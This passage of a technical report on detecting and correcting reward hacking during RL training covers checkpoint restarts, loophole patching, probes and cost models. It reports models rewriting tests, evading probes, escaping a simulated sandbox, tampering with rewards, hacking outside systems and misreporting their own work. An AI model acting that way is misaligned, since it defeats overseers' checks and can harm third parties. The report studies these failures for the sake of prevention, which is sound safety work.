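Here α sets the steering strength. Subtracting the direction from the finished model's activations reduced the trait, but strong steering also lowered the model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Adding the direction during training and removing it afterward limited the trait while preserving more of the model's general ability. This works because the added activations already supply the trait, so training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it.

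The result favours early action, but it compares two kinds of steering rather than two kinds of training. Steering a finished model interferes with every answer it gives, which may be why its ability suffers. A short round of corrective training might reduce ability less. The traits also came from fine-tuning data, not a flawed reward.

The gradient-routing experiments tested the early version in RL, adding a direction for hacking throughout training and removing it afterwards. Hacking fell but didn't disappear, and the models solved fewer arithmetic problems than those trained with gradient routing. The experiments didn't test steering only the finished model, so they don't show whether steering during or after training works better against a hack learned in RL.

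### The skill that hacking displaced

Stopping a hack does not teach the model to solve the task. Khalifa and colleagues show two models attempting a problem from the arithmetic game that asks for 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. Qwen2.5-7B tried a few combinations, found none that worked and rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B changed the target to 175, which it could reach by adding and subtracting. The problem has an honest solution, 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10 = 57, but if a correction taught these models only to leave the files alone, they would still fail it.

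Correction has to restore more skill in some models than in others. When hacking began, the true reward stopped rising in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but it fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which then solved fewer problems honestly than they had earlier in training. Khalifa and colleagues describe these two models as abandoning correct solutions for hacks.

Qwen2.5-7B's true reward recovered under their penalties, which is some evidence that skill can return. But the penalties were already applied while the hack was developing, so this is weak evidence about a model that has hacked for hundreds of steps.

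The gradient-routing experiments, which tested Qwen3-8B models on a version of the game where hacking is impossible, gave a more worrying result. After RL without a countermeasure, two of three runs had collapsed, and the average solve rate was far below that of the model before RL. Closing the loophole at the end would therefore not have left a model that could still solve the game honestly as well as before. This is the main weakness in the argument that waiting keeps hacks visible, since the runs that left the hack easy to detect also did the most damage to honest solving.

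Work on emergent misalignment also suggests that repair can depend on restoring an ability that the harmful training damaged. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports how three harmful datasets changed Qwen2.5-32B's ability to count words. One damaged it badly, one on financial risk damaged it slightly, and one of bad medical advice improved it. Training on word counting then reduced misalignment after the first two, but not after the medical advice. All three datasets damaged the model's ability to recognise its own writing, and training on that skill reduced misalignment in every case. This evidence covers only one model and two abilities.

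For reward hacking, this favours honest solutions to difficult problems over examples that only decline to cheat, because honest solutions can remove the hack and exercise the skill at the same time. The amount of practice also matters. If hacking took over at step 100 of a 400-step run, the model may have missed up to 300 steps of useful training, and a correction that ends as soon as the hacking rate falls will not replace them.

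### Patching one exploit at a time

A late correction often begins when somebody notices a single exploit, and closing that exploit may leave its cause in place. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied repeated patching in 72 environments with simulated regulations, modelled on areas such as finance, healthcare and air travel. In one environment, the model plans a cheap journey and can use a known loophole, which is to buy a ticket with a stop at the real destination and skip the last flight.

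The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes a strategy in plain language, and a simulator turns it into actions and scores the outcome. Whenever a strategy exploits a loophole, the system writes a rule against it and adds the rule to the model's prompt. Any later strategy that breaks the rule earns no reward.

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments. The best scores came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes. In the drug patent and credit card environments, many later strategies earned little but kept the same underlying exploit while appearing to comply with the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches restricted the visible way of earning reward without removing the mechanism behind it. Making the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20 times as large delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the known ones.

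The set-up probably exaggerates how fast exploits return. The reward included a bonus for beating the best score so far, which pushes the model to search for something new, and the model could read each patch and adapt to its wording. The patches also came during RL, not after a long run. But a developer who repairs a reward at the end and resumes RL begins the same cycle, and one late round of correction will fix only the first exploits the developer finds. Similarly, in the Dynalize experiments, the experimenters repaired a reward model once, and the next run developed mostly different bad habits.

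A better correction removes what makes the exploit possible. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, a rule against defining run_tests() could lead the model to interfere with the check in some other way, whereas putting the genuine tests out of its reach would remove that whole class of exploits.

### Whether wider harm arrives with the hack

If learning to hack also makes a model deceptive or hostile elsewhere, the risk of waiting to correct it depends partly on when that change happens. If the change came only long after the hacking began, a developer who noticed the hacking quickly could correct it in time.

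*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's 2025 result with open models. The researchers trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming tasks with three loopholes, such as an answer object that counts as equal to anything. In one set-up, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 generated documents about the hacks, and the prompt did not mention the hacks.

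All four models learned to hack in the first set-up, and both Olmo models did in the second. Wider misalignment was much less consistent. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses from the Olmo models that learned about the hacks from documents.

| Run | Average over six tests | Test that tempts the model to frame a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, first seed | 12.8 | 65 |
| Olmo-7B, second seed | 10.0 | 39 |
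| Olmo-32B, first seed | 6.3 | 25 |
| Olmo-32B, second seed | 5.7 | 15 |

The colleague test accounts for most of the average in the first three runs (10.8 of the 12.8 points in the first) and a little under half in the last. The increase for Olmo-7B is also uncertain, because the model drifted slightly towards misalignment when it trained without any loophole.

These experiments provide little evidence about when the harm begins. Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint in only one run; in the others, they tested a single checkpoint from just after hacking peaked. Training on the documents had already made Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned before RL started. Some of the harm therefore came before the models had received any reward for hacking, and a correction aimed only at the hack might miss it.

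There is clearer evidence of a delay in supervised fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes models trained on insecure code for 40 steps, with checkpoints saved every few steps. In the seven runs that developed wider misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code skill (range 75% to 100%) by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. That checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36. The models thus learned most of the narrow bad habit before the wider harm appeared, but a developer could not have predicted the length of the delay from the step count.

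It is unknown whether RL leaves a similar interval. Insecure code is in the fine-tuning data from the first step, whereas in RL the share of hacks grows as the model learns. A developer would have to run the wider tests at checkpoints on both sides of onset to find out, which takes far less compute than repeating the training.

A single test of the final checkpoint can also miss the hack. In several long runs, Golechha and colleagues saw the reward collapse to near zero after the model had learned to hack. With more training, the model learned to hack again, more robustly than before. They have no explanation for this. A developer who tested the model during the collapse would have found little hacking to correct.

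## Restarting from an earlier checkpoint, and the cost of discarding a run

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a restart in February 2026, during RL on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic believes the habit spread from environments (the tasks and scoring used in RL) whose prompts did mention one. The model also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that predated this behaviour, and changed the environments to keep the model from learning it again.

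### The procedure

To restart a run, a developer has to find out when the hack began to spread, choose a checkpoint from before then, fix the flaw that allowed the hack, remove whatever the affected model produced, and train again.

Saved rollouts are the best evidence for when the hacking began. Once the developer knows what the exploit looks like, they can count it in old rollouts, including those that nobody flagged at the time. A probe that reads the model's activations needs more care. When Wong and colleagues penalised hacks with a probe, the model first found hacks that the probe missed. After hacking had become common, the model's activations also shifted, which lowered the probe's scores. A developer can avoid the second problem by running the saved text through the original model and applying the probe to its activations, which training has not changed.

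The developer can also test the repair with little compute by scoring the saved rollouts again. The repaired check should now fail every known hack and still pass every honest solution.

Because GRPO trains on fresh rollouts, clearing out the contaminated model's output takes little work, but some of it can remain after the old weights are restored. In the experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the model generated rollouts while training continued, and the trainer accepted any up to eight steps old. If a team rolled back such a run without emptying the rollout queue, the restored model would train on rollouts from the contaminated model.

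The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, keeps a running average of past gradients. In Deng and colleagues' runs, each step retains 90% of the previous average. If the developer loaded old weights but kept the newer average, about a third of the discarded run's contribution to it would remain after ten steps. The average should therefore come from the same checkpoint as the weights.

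Data that was used outside the discarded run matters more. The developer may have used rollouts as demonstrations for another model or to retrain a reward model. The developer should remove the hacked rollouts from these datasets but store them for building a monitor. A filter on test results won't catch them.

### Why a checkpoint from before onset may not be clean

The tendency to hack can grow a great deal before onset. Suppose that a model initially hacks once in 10,000 attempts and reaches onset at step 300. Suppose also that its log-odds of hacking, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a hacking rate *p*, rise by the same amount at every step. The rates would then be as follows:

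| Step | Hacking rate | Expected hacks in a batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.6 |
| 200 | 4.4% | 11 |
| 250 | 18% | 45 |
| 300 | 50% | 128 |

The hacking rate rises less smoothly in real runs, so the table only illustrates the problem. At step 100, most batches would contain no hacks, yet the model would already be about 20 times as likely to hack as at the start. If the developer restarted from step 200 and left the loophole open, onset would come after about 100 steps, instead of the 300 it takes from the start of training.

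To choose a checkpoint, the developer can have each candidate attempt many problems with the loophole open and compare its hacking rate with that of the model before RL. At step 100 in this example, it would take about 1,400 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack. A developer who has fully closed the loophole can accept a later checkpoint, because any remaining tendency to hack is no longer rewarded. One relying on a monitor should go back further, because the monitor will miss some hacks and a model restarted from a later checkpoint will be more inclined to try them.

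Some hacks have no sharp onset. In the Dynalize counselling runs without penalties, the average number of bad habits per reply, counted from the list of habits the method had discovered, almost tripled over training. The model already showed some of these habits at the start, so no checkpoint was entirely free of them, and a developer who restarts can only choose a checkpoint where their level is tolerable.

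You also can't tell from a checkpoint's hacking rate how quickly it would relapse, so it helps to train short branches from it before committing to a long run. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* does this on a tiny scale. When the reward of a new experience differs noticeably from the agent's prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent's networks for the same number of updates, one with the experience and one without it, and compares their scores.

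Each check takes 2*l* updates and 2*kn* simulated actions, where *l* is the length of each branch, *k* the number of test episodes and *n* their length. If the scores are always within ε of the true return, the method provably rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. Smaller harms can get through, and the guarantee doesn't stop them from adding up over many experiences.

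On four simple grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. A developer restarting a language model's training could try something similar with whole environments by training two short branches from the chosen checkpoint, one with the suspect environment and one without, and comparing them on a check that the loophole cannot affect. The grid-world and robot experiments don't show how long the branches would need to be in a large model, and a 20-step branch could easily miss a hack that takes 100 steps to spread.

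### Why the second run may hack again

Hacking starts at different times in identical runs, and sometimes not at all, so a second run without hacking can make a useless repair look successful. On Wong and colleagues' easiest problems, the model hacked in six of ten unmonitored runs. A developer who restarted one of those runs from the beginning and changed nothing that mattered would still have about a 40% chance of a run without hacking. Three such runs in a row would happen by luck only about 6% of the time, but few developers could spend the compute on three long runs to check one repair. Scoring the saved hacks again is a much better test, though it covers only hacks the developer already knows about.

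The rest of the environments may contain other loopholes, as Anthropic found after its February restart. By spring the company was producing RL environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass the new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. People had to judge each flag. Some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

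The April figure includes problems unrelated to hacking, so it doesn't mean that one environment in ten was teaching the model to cheat. But it suggests that if developers repair only the exploit that prompted a restart, the model will return to environments with other flaws. The problem may also get worse over time. In its later assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance.

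### What a failed run teaches

A contaminated run contains many examples of the hack, which developers can study even after they discard the run. For example, a restart that discards 150 steps of 256 rollouts each leaves 38,400 attempts to examine.

Such examples are useful for training a probe, as Wong and colleagues did with three hacked runs. When the probe monitored repeats of those runs with the same random seeds, which mainly determine the order of the problems, hacking did not take over in any of them. They also measured how far training had shifted the model's activations to lower the probe's scores. The average shift was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.01), so there was no sign that the model had learned to evade the probe.

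The same probe still suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds, but the model's activations shifted by −0.32 (interval −0.36 to −0.27). Probes trained on data from other tasks had led to a shift of −0.24, so in this respect the specialised probe did no better than a generic one. It had evidently learned something specific to the runs it came from. Some of the problems used to train it may also have appeared in the runs, because the two problem sets overlapped, which could have made it look more reliable than it was.

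They think repeating runs with the same seeds is probably infeasible for most production training, because it takes several complete runs to produce the probe's training data and then the same runs again. A restart from a checkpoint would take less compute, because it needs only one failed run and repeats only part of it, but they did not test exactly that. Once the developer changes the environment or the reward, the model samples different rollouts, so the second run no longer repeats the first. The result with new seeds is therefore safer to rely on, and a developer who builds a probe from a failed run should expect to replace it or check it against something else as training goes on.

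Exploits found in a failed run are also more useful for finding others, as Xiaomi used them, than as a complete list of what to fix.

### Stopping early and keeping an earlier checkpoint

A developer who detects hacking may be able to stop the run and use an earlier checkpoint as the finished model, without further training. This wastes only the steps taken after that checkpoint, but the model misses whatever it would have learned in the rest of the run.

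The counselling experiments allow a comparison with prevention. The table gives their scores on MindEval, the outside benchmark, for a run without penalties and a run with Dynalize throughout. The two "end" columns average the last 50 of 200 steps.

| Aspect of the conversation | No penalties, end | No penalties, best checkpoint | Dynalize, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 3.54 | 3.66 | 3.73 |
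| Ethics and professional conduct | 3.98 | 4.13 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.37 | 3.60 | 3.72 |
| Relationship with the patient | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.79 |
| Communication problems specific to AI | 2.52 | 3.29 | 3.66 |

Keeping the best checkpoint recovered about two thirds of the overall difference between the unpenalised and penalised runs. In creative writing it recovered about 60%. The recovery was smallest for ethics and professional conduct, at 44%, and almost complete for the relationship with the patient.

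These figures slightly overstate the benefit of early stopping. The experimenters picked the best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark they then used to judge it, so part of its lead may be luck. Without an outside benchmark, a developer would also have no way to find the checkpoint where performance peaks.

If the hack is easy to detect, the developer can use the hacking rate instead and stop at onset, as Deng and colleagues assumed when they compared problem orders. They also used SimHack to forecast a cautious run length, the step by which only one run in five would have reached onset. Planning to stop there would avoid most contaminated runs without monitoring.

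The forecasts of this step were less impressive than those of the typical onset. Deng and colleagues scored them with a loss that weights a late forecast four times as heavily as one that is early by the same amount. SimHack's average loss was 0.079, hardly better than the 0.083 they got from five real runs of the same recipe. That loss corresponds to forecasts 10% too late or 39% too early.

Forecasting also takes compute. The ten small reference runs used about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model. That excludes the million attempts by the untrained model, which is as many rollouts as in nearly 4,000 training steps. A forecast is therefore worthwhile only if the developer wants to compare many recipes that start from the same model.

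### A simple cost model

As an illustration, suppose a run takes 1,000 steps and prevention adds the equivalent of 50 more, or 5%. Without prevention, the hack begins to spread around step 300, and the developer notices it at step 400. The developer then restarts from a checkpoint saved at step 250, which wastes 150 steps.

If an unprotected run hacks with probability *p*, waiting wastes 150*p* steps on average. Prevention always takes 50 steps, so it uses fewer steps on average when *p* is greater than one in three.

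The second run may hack as well. If each rerun hacks with probability *q*, a contaminated run needs 1 + *q* + *q*² + … restarts on average, which adds up to 1/(1 − *q*). With *c* for the cost of prevention and *w* for the steps wasted by each restart, prevention pays when

$$p > \frac{c\,(1-q)}{w}$$

If half of reruns hack again, the average contaminated run needs two restarts, and the threshold falls to one in six. It also depends heavily on how soon the developer notices the hack:

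| Steps wasted by each restart | Threshold if no rerun hacks | Threshold if half of reruns hack |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 67% | 33% |
| 150 | 33% | 17% |
| 300 | 17% | 8% |
| 750 | 7% | 3% |

The last row shows a developer who tests only the finished model and then returns to step 250. Relying on a restart therefore wastes few steps only when someone is monitoring the run. Monitoring takes work too, but much of the work of prevention is the same reading of rollouts. If enough inspection to catch the hack by step 400 takes the equivalent of 10 steps, prevention adds only 40 more, and the threshold in the basic case falls from 33% to 27%.

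Other assumptions in the model favour prevention, including that it always works. If prevention stopped only two thirds of the hacking, the thresholds would rise from one in three to one in two, and from one in six to one in four.

The formula can also help in choosing a checkpoint. With *q* at one half, restarts waste an average of 300 steps per contaminated run. Going back 50 steps further raises the waste per restart from 150 steps to 200, but it reduces the average waste per contaminated run if it lowers the chance of another hack below one in three.

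The probability *p* is hard to know. In Wong and colleagues' runs without a monitor, hacking occurred between 60% and 100% of the time, but they had chosen tasks with a known loophole. A commercial run mixes many environments, each of which may have its own loophole. Even if each loophole had a 5% chance of spreading, hacking would occur in about a third of runs with eight independent loopholes, which is the threshold in the basic case.

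### Delay, lost ability and hacking that remains

Steps of computing are only part of the cost. Let *d* be the cost of the delay caused by each restart, ℓ the value of any ability the model loses through prevention, and *H* the harm done by a finished model that still hacks, all expressed in steps. If such a model results with probability *r*₁ under prevention and *r*₀ without it, prevention pays when

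$$c + \ell + r_1 H \;<\; \frac{p}{1-q}\,(w + d) + r_0 H$$

If the delay from a restart does as much harm as the 150 wasted steps, the threshold falls from one in three to one in six. If instead prevention makes the model worse by as much as losing 50 steps would, the threshold rises to two in three. Prevention could plausibly do that much harm, given the losses that Wong and colleagues measured.

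The harm term can outweigh everything else. If shipping a model that hacks is as bad as losing ten runs, or 10,000 steps, then lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth 100 steps, twice as many as prevention uses. But a model can also learn to hide its hacks from a monitor, in which case *r*₁ could be higher than *r*₀, so acting early doesn't always lower the risk.

Anthropic tested how harmful the remaining hacking can be. It trained a large, Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments that models had hacked in earlier runs or that reviewers had found to be hackable, then tested it in simulated scenarios modelled partly on recent security incidents. The model broke out of the simulated sandbox meant to contain it and attacked simulated company and third-party systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy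 a grader.

The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less, so the training is the likely cause. But a model trained on environments chosen for their flaws is exposed to far more hacking than one whose run contains a few missed loopholes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that *H* can be large than that a low rate of hacking leads to such behaviour.

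### What training runs cost

By Xiaomi's figures, RL for its larger model cost $2.6 million, so a restart that wasted 15% of the run would have cost about $390,000. Xiaomi spent 12.7% of the run on its grader. If prevention cost that much, instead of the 5% assumed above, it would save money only if more than 85% of unprotected runs hacked, or more than 42% if half of reruns hacked again. The 12.7% overstates the cost of preventing hacks, because the grader was also used for other things.

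Restarting takes very little compute for the small models used in most of the research. Deng and colleagues' runs of the 4-billion-parameter model used about a quarter of a GPU-hour per step, so discarding 150 steps would waste about 38 GPU-hours. Researchers can repeat such runs ten times, which is why their experiments provide little evidence about when a large developer should restart.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If an RL run used that many GPUs, discarding three days of training would waste 7.2 million GPU-hours, or about $14 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The actual cost could be much lower, since RL may use only some of the GPUs. The cost may also be rising, because RL takes a growing share of training compute and in some cases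 matches or exceeds pretraining, according to the Dynalize experimenters.

Investigating an incident can cost as much as a restart. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate. Even the lower figure is more than Xiaomi's whole RL budget.

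Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic both partly attributed the problems behind their incidents to their RL environments. Better prevention during RL might therefore have saved some of this money, but nobody has shown how much of the agents' behaviour came from reward hacking.

### Pauses and a withheld release

Unlike Anthropic's February restart, OpenAI's responses in 2026 were pauses in training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company "restarted" this run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. This report treats that as resuming a paused run, because OpenAI's account mentions no return to an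 earlier checkpoint.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed RL on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

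A pause delays training but keeps everything the model has learned, including any hacks. A team can use the time to repair environments, but they still have to choose afterwards between continuing from the current weights and returning to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI's pauses mainly concerned containment and monitoring, which limit the damage a misbehaving model can do regardless of which checkpoint training resumes from.

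Anthropic combined a pause with prevention. In August, it reported that it had suspended higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape from them. It adjusted the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. By the time of the report, most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or an updated classifier. Suspending only the suspect environments disrupts training less than stopping it entirely, if the developer can tell which ones are suspect.

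Faster detection would also reduce how much training a restart discards. Fortune reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. If reward hacks triggered such alerts, a restart might discard hours of training instead of days. However, an alarm designed for security breaches may not go off when a model rewrites a unit test.

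OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on reporting its work to users.

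These faults resemble what Anthropic saw in its deliberately contaminated model, but OpenAI did not attribute them to reward hacking. GPT-6.1's predecessor had behaved much better in OpenAI's tests than the model before it, which the company credited partly to more careful grading during RL, but this evidently did not guarantee good behavior in the next model. Because the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 came late in its development, OpenAI would have to discard much more than Anthropic's three days if it went back to a checkpoint from before the faults appeared.
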